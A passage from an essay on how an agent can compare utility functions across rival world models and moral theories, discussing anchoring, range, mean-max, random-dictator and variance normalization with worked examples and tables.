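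Another of Tomasik's examples is closer to a question about world models. It uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a universe keeps splitting into branches. Suppose one universe splits overnight into 1,000 equal branches, and an agent can produce either 2 units of value today or 1 unit in every branch tomorrow. The agent may know all the physics and still be unsure whether each branch matters as much as the original universe or only a thousandth as much. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. If it fixes the value of the original universe at 1, acting tomorrow is worth 500.5 and acting today is worth 2. If it fixes the value of a branch at 1, acting today is worth 1,001 and acting tomorrow is worth 1,000.

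Tomasik doubts that any fully satisfactory solution exists. He considers giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 on every hypothesis, which makes the agent indifferent between helping the human and helping the elephants, but he rejects this as a general rule. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction, and to let the factions bargain over how to divide the agent's resources. For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts 2/3 as much as a human and that it counts 1/10 as much. Tomasik would have her let the two factions bargain rather than average the two figures and conclude that a chicken counts about 0.38 as much.

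### Is a larger universe a hundred times as valuable?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the two-envelopes problem against Wei Dai, who had argued for seeking value in universes much larger than ours. Christiano suspected that Dai was making this kind of mistake if he valued those universes a hundred times as much as ours. Christiano thought that someone with 10 per cent credence that large and small universes matter equally shouldn't end up with a ratio that high.

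Whether he is right depends on the anchor, which neither of them specified. Suppose the remaining 90 per cent goes to a view on which a large universe is worth 111 small ones. If we fix the value of the small universe, the large one is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 111 = 100 small universes. If we fix the value of the large one, the small one is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9/111 ≈ 0.108 large universes, so the ratio is only about 9. Replacing 111 with a billion raises the first ratio to 900 million, but the second stays below 10, because the 10 per cent credence that the two are equally valuable makes a small universe worth at least a tenth of a large one.

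Christiano's objection therefore seems to depend on fixing the value of the large universe across views, and Dai's position on fixing the value of the small one. Dai asked how total utilitarians would feel about learning that our universe could support 10^(10^120) computing operations instead of 10¹²⁰. He thought that more than 80 per cent of the part of him that cares about wasting astronomical resources would find the larger universe at least a hundred times as valuable. Christiano put his own figure at 50 or 60 per cent. He also mentioned a ratio of only 5, and Dai asked where it came from. Neither derived it, but if one gives 80 per cent credence to views on which size matters and 20 per cent to views on which the two universes are equally valuable, fixing the large universe's value caps the ratio at 5.

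An anchor chosen for its familiarity gives different results depending on who chooses it. Humans who fix the value of human suffering and aliens who fix the value of alien suffering can each conclude that the other's suffering matters more in expectation, even if both have the same evidence. The same problem arises if we anchor on the small universe because it is the one we know, much as the human brain was the one we had measured in Tomasik's solvable case. Inhabitants of a large universe who fixed the value of their own would get a much lower ratio than ours.

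Part of Dai's question does not need an anchor between theories. A total utilitarian who is unsure how large the universe is has one utility function and is uncertain only about the facts, so she can multiply the utility of each possibility by its probability. The problem arises when we weigh her view against that of people who value a large and a small universe equally, perhaps because they care about the density of good things rather than their number. Dai proposed giving each way of valuing universes its own seat in a moral parliament, with a weight equal to its plausibility. Christiano accepted that some members would care far more about other universes, but he denied that they would dominate, because a significant group cares about this one.

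### Money and other resources

In reply to Garrabrant's example, someone proposed money as the anchor. An agent can ask how much it would pay under each hypothesis to save a human life, and how much to save a chicken. The objection was that this only normalizes on the dollar, and one could equally ask how many chickens the agent would kill to save a human. The proposer then said the real anchor was effort, and ultimately the agent's own pleasure and pain.

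Falling back from money to pleasure as the anchor seems right to me in one respect, because a dollar gets its value from what it buys.

If the agent would spend every dollar on saving lives, a dollar's value depends on the value of the lives it can save, so fixing the dollar's value indirectly fixes the value of a human or a chicken. The agent's own pleasure is a better unit, because the agent can be sure how much its comfort matters while doubting how much chickens matter. But if the agent gives its comfort the same value under every hypothesis, the hypotheses with the most at stake for others will determine its choices.

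In his exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested a different resource anchor, based on acausal trade between universes. In acausal trade, parties who cannot communicate each do what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same. Suppose our descendants come to control this universe's resources and can trade some of them for influence over universes of whatever kind they prefer. In a frictionless market, the worth of those resources to anyone would depend on their price rather than on that person's tastes. Christiano compared this to a worker whose choice between work and leisure depends on what her output sells for rather than on how much she wants it herself.

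On this proposal, an agent would base the exchange rate on the preferences of everyone who controls astronomical resources, rather than on its own moral views. It would estimate those preferences and weight each holder's by the market value of their resources. Christiano expected these preferences to be more spread out than any one person's, which would count against caring much less about small universes.

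Dai replied that this treats successful trade as the default. He thought acausal trade was not much more likely to work than the other ways of influencing large universes that he had listed, and he wanted to compare all of them with creating good lives in this universe. Trade is also harder between rival world models, because if only one of them is true, a small universe has no large one to trade with. The parties would have to honour a bargain they would have made before learning which model was true, which Christiano assumed was possible. Even then, a price is only what a resource can be exchanged for, so an agent could accept the price and still wonder how much the resource matters in each model.

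### Assigning values without comparing theories

In 2020, Jennifer Rose Carr proposed a way to avoid comparing value across moral theories. Her agent divides its credence among hypotheses about how valuable the available options really are, rather than among moral theories, and then maximizes expected value. Carr argues that the agent never has to compare theories, since none appear in the calculation.

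Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that the calculation works once all the hypotheses share a unit, but asks what could justify the shared unit. He imagines Extani*, who is unsure whether he may eat fish. Extani* finds a blog post by the philosopher Peter Singer that recommends maximizing one function, and an old manuscript by an earlier philosopher, W. D. Ross, that recommends maximizing another. Although Extani* has only the two functions and no theories to think about, he still has no reason to believe that one unit in Singer's function equals one unit in Ross's.

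Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose doubts about eating fish come from her own conflicting intuitions. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible next to human concerns. Eating the fish then has a value of 1, avoiding it has a value of −1 because it would frustrate her, and a neutral act has a value of 0. Keeping the same unit, she then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Her frustration is equally bad under this hypothesis, so avoiding the fish still has a value of −1, but eating it has a value of −6. She gives the two hypotheses equal credence, so eating the fish has an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has −1, and she leaves the fish.

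Inti's answer depends on using her frustration as an anchor. If she multiplied the values on the first hypothesis by more than 2.5, she would eat the fish. Aboodi thinks Inti can justify keeping the frustration constant because she built both hypotheses herself, from one body of evidence, using one unit. Calling them theories would make no difference. So Carr's proposal may work only where an explicit comparison between theories would also work, though it does show that the comparison needn't be a separate step.

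### Scepticism about comparison

Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that the judgements of different ethical theories cannot be compared. Tarsney lists him, Brian Hedden, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman among the critics who emphasize this problem when they reject maximizing expected value across moral theories. Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favorite Theory instead. Broome's doubts about shared units also count against maximizing expected value across theories.

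Tarsney illustrates the worry with someone who has equal credence in classical utilitarianism and in an absolute prohibition on killing, and who must decide whether to kill one person to save five. To decide by expected value, she needs to know how many lives saved would outweigh the wrong of killing. If the answer were seven, it is hard to see what could make it seven rather than six or twelve, or how anyone could find out.

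He replies that a hard case like this does not undermine the easy ones. Clara can compare her theories, so the critics cannot conclude that nobody should weigh moral theories against each other. He sorts theories into comparability classes, whose members share enough content to support a comparison, and leaves open how much of ethics these classes cover. This answers the claim that comparison is never possible, but it doesn't help the person deciding whether to kill, and a critic could reasonably say that people wanted a theory for cases like hers.

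Uncertainty between world models is harder to place on either side of the dispute. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* separates ignorance of descriptive facts from ignorance of what is good or permissible. His example of the first is someone who wonders whether the pills she might give a friend with a headache are painkillers or rat poison. Uncertainty between world models is also descriptive, but each model may have its own utility function, while the same utility function applies whichever pills she has. Tarsney's proposed boundary fits this situation better because it separates uncertainties that prevent a comparison from those that allow one, whether they concern morality or facts.

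Aboodi's contrast suggests where that boundary might lie for world models. The programmer who wrote a utility function for each corridor is in Inti's position if she meant a move at the right end to matter equally in both, because she then built the functions to share a unit. An agent that took one model and its utility function from one expert, and another model and its utility function from a second expert, would be in Extani*'s position.

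## Giving every model the same distance between best and worst

An agent in Extani*'s position has two utility functions and nothing that both of them value. It can still compare them by their shape, because every utility function over a finite list of policies has a highest and a lowest value. Range normalization makes the distance between these two values the same for every model.

Write Uᵢ(π) for the expected utility of policy π under model i, and maxᵢ and minᵢ for the highest and lowest values of Uᵢ over the policies. The normalized function is

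Ûᵢ(π) = (Uᵢ(π) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

which is 0 for the worst policy and 1 for the best. The agent then picks the policy with the highest credence-weighted sum, Σ pᵢÛᵢ(π). If someone replaces Uᵢ with aUᵢ + b, the b disappears in the subtractions and the a disappears in the division, so the arbitrary unit no longer affects the choice. If every policy has the same utility under some model, the formula divides by zero, but the agent can simply leave that model out, since it gives no reason to prefer any policy.

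In the ten-policy example, utilities run from 0 to 1 in the compact model and from 0 to 1,000 in the expansive model, so the agent divides the expansive utilities by 1,000. Policies 1 to 5 then score 0.6 and policy 10 scores 0.4. Multiplying the expansive column by a billion would not change these scores, because the range grows by the same factor. The agent chooses policy 10 only if its credence in the expansive model is above one half.

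My Favorite Option gives the same answer here, because every policy is either the best or the worst under each model. The two rules can differ when a policy falls between best and worst. A policy that saved 0.8 lives under the compact model and 500 under the expansive one would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and win, even though it is not the best under either model.

### The zero-one rule

In welfare economics, the same procedure is called the zero-one rule, and it dates back to at least 1959. Its defenders usually argue that it is fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gave a different argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). He argues that if a person's utility measures only how far the world satisfies her preferences, then two people at the bottom of their rankings must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. Similar reasoning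 applies at the top. Hausman concludes that if utilities are bounded, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare them.

Hausman did not recommend this rule. According to Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, he thought it unfair and took this as a reason to deny that well-being consists in satisfying preferences. One awkward result is that people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, because their lives fall further short of the best they can imagine. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, someone objected that the rule makes a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a human's. Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that no other comparison is possible.

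Hausman's argument could apply to a world model whose utility function expresses only preferences. It doesn't apply if the numbers in the ten-policy example stand for lives. The best policy under the compact model saves one life and the best under the expansive model saves 1,000, so the second achieves more in an obvious respect, even though both are at the top of their scales.

In economics, "relative utilitarianism" means ranking options by the sum of people's utilities after scaling each person's from 0 to 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet several apparently reasonable conditions together. One of these, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a group's choice from a set of options to depend only on what its members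 think of those options. Dhillon and Mertens relax this condition so that the strength of people's preferences can count. They open by quoting an argument that we can tell how strongly someone prefers one thing to another only by bringing in further alternatives.

Such derivations also need some form of impartiality. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, require that swapping two people's preferences leave the result unchanged. The equivalent condition for world models would require that swapping the utility functions of two equally probable models leave the result unchanged. Someone who thinks that a life matters equally in both models would reject this condition.

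Ted Lockhart introduced the rule to the debate on moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In each situation, the principle treats every theory's best available action as equally right, and does the same for every theory's worst, unless a theory rates all the actions equally. Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, found this implausible because much more may be at stake in a situation according to one theory than according to another. Anyone who wants policy 10 to win because it might save 1,000 lives would object to the rule for the same reason.

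### Armstrong's case for the rule

Armstrong compares five normalization rules in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which presents his work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. He considers range normalization the crudest, but it is the only one with all the formal properties he wanted.

Duplicate policies do not affect the scale, because it depends only on the highest and lowest utility under each model. Suppose policy 10 comes in a hundred versions that differ only in the order of two unimportant steps. Listing them all separately does not change the highest or lowest utility under either model. A rule that depends on an average over policies can give a different answer when these duplicates are added.

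Distinctions that affect none of the utility functions also leave the scale unchanged. Suppose the agent will learn before acting whether it is in world X or world Y, each with probability 1/2, and its policy specifies an action for each. The best policy takes the best action in both worlds, so its expected utility is half the best result in X plus half the best result in Y. Now divide Y into two worlds with probability 1/4 each, which differ only in whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or slightly bluer than expected. The best result in Y is now weighted by 1/4 twice instead of by 1/2 once, so the expected utility of the best policy is the same, as is that of the worst. Under variance normalization, which equalizes the spread of utilities across policies, such a split can change the scale. Armstrong considers this a big worry because the agent could no longer ignore irrelevant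 details such as the colour of ink in a proposal.

Finally, the rule treats a utility function and its negation alike. Reversing the sign of every utility swaps the best and worst policies but leaves the distance between them unchanged. If the agent has equal credence in a model that implies it should produce as much of something as possible and one that implies it should produce as little as possible, the rule gives the two models equal weight.

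Armstrong still doubts whether the worst outcome should matter at all, and he suspects that using it leaves an agent open to extortion. Suppose the ten-policy example also had a policy 11, which loses nine lives under the compact model and has no effect under the expansive one. No sensible agent would choose policy 11, but it widens the compact model's range from one life to ten, so saving a life now raises a policy's normalized utility under that model by only 0.1. Policies 1 to 5 still score 0.6, but policy 10 now scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94, so the agent chooses it. Anyone who can add a very bad policy to the agent's options can therefore change which of the other policies it chooses.

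A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar complaint, that the rule lets very remote possibilities determine behaviour, and suggested using a dollar as the anchor instead. Armstrong replied that the value of a dollar depends only on the utility function near the present situation, so two very similar functions could receive very different weights. The commenter later found another problem with the dollar anchor. Suppose one theory says that utility is the logarithm of the money spent on what the theory values. As the agent spends less, an extra dollar adds more utility, so fixing the dollar's value reduces the theory's weight. The agent then spends even less, and eventually nothing.

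### A lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony

The main objection to range normalization comes from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. They imagine Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying. Her other 99 per cent is in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

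Under the absolute ban, lying is at the bottom of the scale and telling the truth is at the top. Equalizing the ranges makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony are according to the utilitarian theory. Suppose Sophie's family has four members, and a happy life is as far above zero as a life of agony is below it. Saving the family then covers 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. Lying has an expected gain of 0.99 × 4/20,000,000,000, or about 0.0000000002, and an expected loss of 0.01, about 50 million times as much. Even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001 per cent, the expected loss would still be about 50 times the expected gain. Equalizing the ranges therefore implies that Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find incredible.

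They trace the result to how each theory distributes value across options. The absolute ban is what they call a "Bipolar" theory, in which options fall into two groups with almost no differences inside each group. The bounded utilitarian theory is an "Outlier" theory, in which nearly all options have similar values and a few are extremely good or extremely bad. An ordinary decision about lying covers the whole range of the Bipolar theory but only a minute part of the Outlier theory's range. The rule favours Bipolar theories because it depends only on the two extremes, not on how the other options are distributed between them. This conflicts with the principle of equal say, that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions.

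World models can differ in the same way. In the ten-policy example, both models have a range of 1 after normalization. Suppose the agent regularly has to choose between two of the ten policies. The compact model gives the two policies different utilities in 25 of the 45 possible pairs, while the expansive model does so in only 9, because nine of its policies are equally useless. The compact model therefore affects far more of these decisions, even at equal credence.

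### Which options set the range

Sophie cannot condemn ten billion people to agony, so it may seem wrong to let that outcome set her scale. The same worry arises with two people, A and B, who have identical preferences except that A also strongly wants the Milky Way to have an odd number of stars. Suppose everything else they care about covers 1 unit of utility for each, and an odd number of stars is worth 99 units to A. If the range covers all outcomes, A's range is 100 and B's is 1. After normalization, each of A's everyday preferences counts a hundredth as much as the same preference in B, although neither can change the number of stars.

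If the range covers only policies, the problem disappears. No policy changes the chance of an odd number, so A's wish adds the same constant to every policy's expected utility, and A's range is 1, like B's. Even a policy that raised the chance by one in a million would add only about 0.0001 to expected utility. Armstrong replied similarly to the commenter who worried about remote possibilities, pointing out that his range covers expected utility given a policy. So an enormous but unreachable good in one world model does not shrink the other differences in that model. But if A learned how to destroy single stars and count the rest, A's range would grow to 100 and A's everyday preferences would lose nearly all their weight.

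Restricting the range in this way helps less in Sophie's case. Suppose that, according to the utilitarian theory, the best and worst policies she could follow in her life differ by only 1,000 lives. Saving her family is then worth 0.4 per cent of the range, which is still too little to outweigh 1 per cent credence in the ban.

Lockhart's version would let her lie, because it is narrow, which means it sets the scale separately for each decision. She can only lie or tell the truth, so each theory scores one option 1 and the other 0, and lying wins by 0.99 to 0.01. But lying would win by the same margin if it saved her family only a minute's wait. With two options, narrow range normalization always picks the one favored by the theories with more total credence, however much is at stake.

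Peitler and Schlag give an example in which it seems clearly wrong to ignore alternatives outside the current decision. Five kindergarten children will receive either x or y. Four of them prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If x and y alone set each child's range, x scores 4 and y scores 1. The result changes if the range also includes alternatives that are possible but not currently available, in each of which one of the first four children dies. The extra toy is then a tiny fraction of the range for those four, so y scores almost 5 and x scores 4.

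Peitler and Schlag derive both versions of relative utilitarianism from axioms. If preferences about unavailable options must not matter, the normalization has to use the current options. If removing an option must never change how the remaining ones compare, the normalization has to use every alternative possible in the setting. Choosing between the versions means choosing which of these two Arrow conditions to relax. Dhillon and Mertens chose the wider set. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), they assume it includes everyone's best and worst alternatives in a universal set.

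Sepielli (2013) objects in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* that Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on which others are available, as the ranking of policies 1 to 5 against policy 10 depended on policy 11. He adds that following the principle can lead to a dominated course of action. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer broad rules, which set the scale once over all the decisions an agent might face, partly because narrow rules can produce cycles. More importantly for them, a broad rule allows a decision to have high stakes on one theory and low stakes on another. For example, telling a lie might matter a great deal to a Kantian and very little to a utilitarian.

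Broad rules are much harder to use, since the agent has to know roughly where its present options lie among all the options it could ever have. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept this difficulty because they want a standard for which choices are correct, not a procedure for making them. The difficulty matters more for an agent that has to act on the rule, especially if the best and worst policies in an expansive model are the ones it understands least.

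### Measuring from a reference policy

Sepielli also calls Lockhart's principle arbitrary, and asks why we should equalize the distance between the best and worst options rather than, say, between the best and the average. Amartya Sen made a similar point about comparing people's utilities in 1970, with a scale that amounts to equalizing the distance between the average and the worst. Both alternatives are possible rules, known as mean-max and mean-min, though neither writer was recommending his own.

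Armstrong finds mean-max the most appealing of his five rules. The mean is the expected utility of a policy picked at random, and he thinks an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. He sees no such meaning in mean-min, which measures the distance from a disaster to a random policy.

In the ten-policy example, the average utility is 0.5 under the compact model and 100 under the expansive one. Mean-max therefore divides the compact utilities by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the expansive ones by 1,000 − 100 = 900. Mean-min divides them by 0.5 and 100, respectively. The table gives the credence-weighted scores, with the worst policy in each model set to 0. The last row uses a rule explained below.

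| Rule | Policies 1 to 5 | Policy 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean-max | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Mean-min | 1.2 | 4 |
| Random dictator | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Mean-min chooses policy 10 because, in the expansive model, one policy is far better than the average and the average is close to the worst. Mean-max reduces the influence of such a model. If the signs in the expansive model are reversed, so that policy 10 causes 1,000 deaths and the others cause none, the average is −100 and the best is 0, so mean-max divides by 100 instead of 900. Preventing 1,000 deaths would then count nine times as much as saving 1,000 lives did before. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules because they see no reason to treat rare, extremely good options differently from rare, extremely bad ones.

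Both rules also depend on how we count the policies. If the list includes a hundred versions of policy 10, most policies on it save 1,000 lives under the expansive model. This raises that model's average to about 917, and mean-max now chooses policy 10 by about 4.8 to 0.6.

Armstrong raises several such problems in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). If picking at random means typing random characters, an option with a short name comes up more often than one with a long name. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether the first should count once or twenty times. A random policy may also do things that make no sense under any utility function the agent takes seriously.

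He therefore proposes a different baseline, the random dictator policy. The agent imagines picking a model at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and following the best policy under that model. It then makes the distance between this baseline and the best policy the same under every model. In the ten-policy example, the baseline follows one of policies 1 to 5 with probability 0.6 and policy 10 with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.6 under the compact model and 400 under the expansive one. Its distances from the best policy are 0.4 and 600, respectively. Duplicate policies no longer matter, and the baseline never includes a policy that is bad under every model.

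However, credence now counts twice. The compact model has the higher credence, so the baseline is closer to that model's best policy, and dividing by the shorter distance increases the model's weight before the agent multiplies by credence again. Policies 1 to 5 lead by 1.5 to 0.67, a ratio of 9 to 4, although the odds on the two models are only 3 to 2. If the credences were 90 and 10 per cent, the ratio would be 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Several utility functions that roughly agree would increase one another's weight in the same way. Armstrong considers using the square root of each credence when combining the functions, but he finds that the obvious corrections make the result jump in some cases. He isn't sure how serious the double counting is.

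A commenter on Armstrong's post worried that a random dictator never picks a compromise that is everybody's second choice. Armstrong replied that the random-dictator baseline only sets the scale. Suppose there are n equally probable utility functions, each with its own favourite worth 1, a shared second choice worth 1/2, and everything else worth 0. All the functions get the same scale, so each favourite has a total utility of 1 and the compromise has n/2. The agent therefore chooses the compromise whenever there are more than two functions.

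Another commenter pointed out that if separate agents could choose which policy to contribute to the baseline, each might give up a little of its own utility to contribute one that is terrible for the others. This would widen the gap between the baseline and the others' best policies, reducing their weights. World models can't act strategically, but a similar effect can occur by accident when several policies are equally good under one model but not under another. The baseline then depends on which of these policies the agent uses, and the definition doesn't specify one.

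## Giving every model the same variance

Range normalization sets a model's scale using only its two most extreme policies, which is why a 1 per cent credence that lying is forbidden could outweigh the lives of Sophie's family. Variance normalization uses every policy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude that it is the best rule of this kind because it best captures the principle of equal say. Their argument is about moral theories, and some of its assumptions fit world models badly.

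### The case for equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want a rule that is neutral between theories, so they want equally probable theories to have equal influence. Whichever theory someone is very confident in, the rule should not generally recommend acts that are terrible according to that theory.

In one example, a person is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism. Her remaining credence is in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The two views seem to agree about the value of a life, so a life is the natural unit for comparing them. But a lie is then as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so she must not lie even to save billions of people.

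The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories truly compare. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance normalization only for theories that have no true comparison. Their example is utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Both views imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so saving a life might seem a suitable anchor.

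Suppose a drug would give Annie nine more years. The utilitarian values a life at its length in years, and the prioritarian values it at the square root of that length. If we scale the two views so that saving Annie is worth the same on both, we get a different scale for each age she might be. If she is 16, saving her is worth 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If she is 64, saving her is still worth 9 on the utilitarian view but √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

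If we apply this restriction to world models, an agent whose models contain the same kind of lives shouldn't use variance normalization, but an agent unsure whether a classical or a quantum model is correct might. The ten-policy example meets the restriction only if the units in its two columns no longer stand for lives.

### Comparing policies by their z-scores

Suppose there are n policies and each counts equally. The mean and variance of utility under model i are

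μᵢ = (1/n) Σ Uᵢ(π) and σᵢ² = (1/n) Σ (Uᵢ(π) − μᵢ)²,

and the normalized utility function is

Ûᵢ(π) = (Uᵢ(π) − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Statisticians call this a z-score and use it to compare quantities that have no common unit. It measures how many standard deviations a policy lies above or below the mean. As with range normalization, the arbitrary unit cancels out.

In the ten-policy example, the compact model has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expansive model has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 300.

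| Policy | z-score, compact model | z-score, expansive model | Credence-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | 1 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| 6 to 9 (each) | −1 | −0.33 | −0.73 |
| 10 | −1 | 3 | 0.60 |

If we set the worst policy in each model to 0, as in the earlier comparison of rules, policy 10 scores highest at 1.33, and policies 1 to 5 each score 1.2. The agent would choose policy 10 at any credence in the expansive model above 3/8, whereas range normalization required more than one half.

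The squares of the z-scores add up to 10 in both columns. In the compact column, each policy contributes 1. In the expansive column, policy 10 contributes 9 and the other nine policies together contribute 1. The expansive model has no influence on choices among the first nine policies but a large influence on whether the agent chooses policy 10.

Models that already share a unit need different treatment. Suppose the expansive model has two versions, and policy 10 is worth 1,000 units of a good in one and 10 units of the same good in the other. Giving each version a variance of 1 would make these two outcomes equally valuable and discard a comparison the agent already had. For such theories, MacAskill and colleagues pool the values on the common scale and normalize the group as a whole.

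Variance normalization also reduces the influence of the absolute ban on lying in Sophie's case. Suppose one option in ten involves a lie. The standard deviation under the ban is then 0.3 of the difference in value between lying and telling the truth. A lie is therefore about 3.3 standard deviations worse than the truth, or 0.033 after multiplying by her 1 per cent credence in the ban. Saving her family of four is worth 0.99 × 4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation under the utilitarian theory, measured in lives. She should lie if σ is below about 119 lives.

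This is much more reasonable than letting ten billion lives set the scale, but rare extremes can still matter a great deal because variance depends on squared distances. If more than about one option in 7 × 10¹⁵ involved ten billion happy lives or ten billion lives of agony, those options alone would raise σ above 119, and Sophie would again have to tell the murderer the truth.

### Distance from indifference

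The first argument for variance normalization starts from a utility function that gives every option the same value. Such a constant function never affects a choice, however much credence it has. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest constant function.

With two options, A and B, we can draw each utility function as a point on a graph, with the value of A on one axis and the value of B on the other. The constant functions form the diagonal. A function that gives A −4 and B 1 is closest to the constant function that gives both −1.5, at a distance of √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5. A function that gives A 3 and B 4 is only about 0.7 from the diagonal. To give the two functions equal influence, we rescale them until they are equally far from the diagonal.

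With n options, the graph has n dimensions. The nearest constant function gives every option the mean value μ, at a distance of

√(Σ (U(π) − μ)²) = √n × σ.

Equalizing the distances therefore equalizes the variances. (The published proof calls the distance the standard deviation and leaves out √n. The slip is harmless as long as every function covers the same number of options, because √n then multiplies every distance equally.)

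The result depends on using ordinary, or Euclidean, distance. Other measures of distance support other rules.

| Measure of distance | Value of the nearest constant function | What the rule makes equal |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared differences | Mean | Variance |
| Sum of absolute differences | Median | Mean absolute deviation from the median |
| Largest single difference | Midpoint between best and worst | Range |

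So the argument rules out mean-max and mean-min but not range normalization, which the same philosophers reject because of cases like Sophie's. They concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct here. Euclidean distance is special because it treats all directions in the space alike.

I doubt this feature has much to do with influence. All three measures already treat the options alike, since relabeling the options changes none of them. Euclidean distance also stays the same under rotations, which can turn a function that values one option highly into one that values several options moderately. The argument was supposed to settle, among other things, whether two such functions have equal influence.

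### The chance of tipping a decision

The second argument, which MacAskill and colleagues find more compelling, is based on voting power. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Theories have credences instead of single votes, so a theory's power depends on how a tiny increase in its credence would affect the agent's choices.

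If S is the credence-weighted sum before the increase, T is the theory's normalized utility function and ε is the added credence, the new sum is (1 − ε)S + εT. If option A scores d higher than option B under T, the added credence changes their order only if B scores higher than A under S by less than εd/(1 − ε), which is close to εd when ε is small.

For example, suppose the difference between A and B in S is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10, and the theory gains 1 per cent of credence. If d is 4, the probability of changing the choice from B to A is about 0.2 per cent. If d is 8, it is about 0.4 per cent. This probability is proportional to d, so its average over all pairs of options is proportional to the mean absolute difference between two options. Theories therefore have the same probability of being decisive when their mean absolute differences are equal.

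But a utilitarian would care far more about tipping a decision over a million lives than one over a pinprick. We can allow for this by multiplying the probability of tipping the choice by the gain. The expected gain is about 0.2 per cent of 4, or 0.008, in the first case and 0.4 per cent of 8, or 0.032, in the second. It quadruples when d doubles because it is proportional to d². The average squared difference between two options picked at random is twice the variance, so giving every theory the same expected gain means giving them all the same variance.

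The size of a gain depends on the theory's unit, which is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore require the agent to measure gains on the same scale it uses to choose. They prove that, under this requirement, variance normalization is the only rule that gives every theory the same expected gain.

Their theorem needs several assumptions about the agent's beliefs before it divides its credence among particular theories. Two are technical and ensure that the relevant probabilities change smoothly and have finite averages. The other three express ignorance:

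- Relabeling the options does not change the probability of any pattern of values.
- Almost no pattern of values has zero probability density, so the agent cannot rule out broad classes of theories in advance.
- The probability that one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.

Duplicate options conflict with these assumptions. Suppose policy 10 has two versions, and the agent knows that every model will give them the same value. The agent can then rule out every pattern that gives them different values, which violates the second ignorance assumption. If the two versions are always available together, the third assumption fails as well. So the theorem doesn't support variance normalization in the cases where critics think it goes wrong.

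### Ten policies or three kinds of policy

Within each model, policies 1 to 5 are equivalent, and so are policies 6 to 9. We could therefore describe the agent as choosing among three kinds of policy: one that helps under the compact model, one that never helps, and one that helps under the expansive model. The table compares the scores for the two descriptions, weighting every item on a list equally and setting the worst policy in each model to 0.

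| What the rule makes equal | Ten policies: 1 to 5 | Ten policies: 10 | Three kinds: 1 to 5 | Three kinds: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.2 | 2.22 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Merging the duplicates reverses the decision under every rule except range normalization. On the list of ten, half the policies succeed under the compact model but only one in ten succeeds under the expansive model. The standard deviation is therefore half the distance between best and worst under the compact model and three tenths of it under the expansive model, so dividing by it gives the expansive model more influence. On the list of three, one item succeeds under each model, so this advantage disappears and the agent follows the model with the higher credence.

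Armstrong objects to this dependence on duplicates, and irrelevant facts create a similar problem. He describes an agent that will learn whether it is in world X or world Y. Suppose one model's utilities depend only on what the agent does in X, a second model's utilities depend only on what it does in Y, and both sets of utilities have the same variance.

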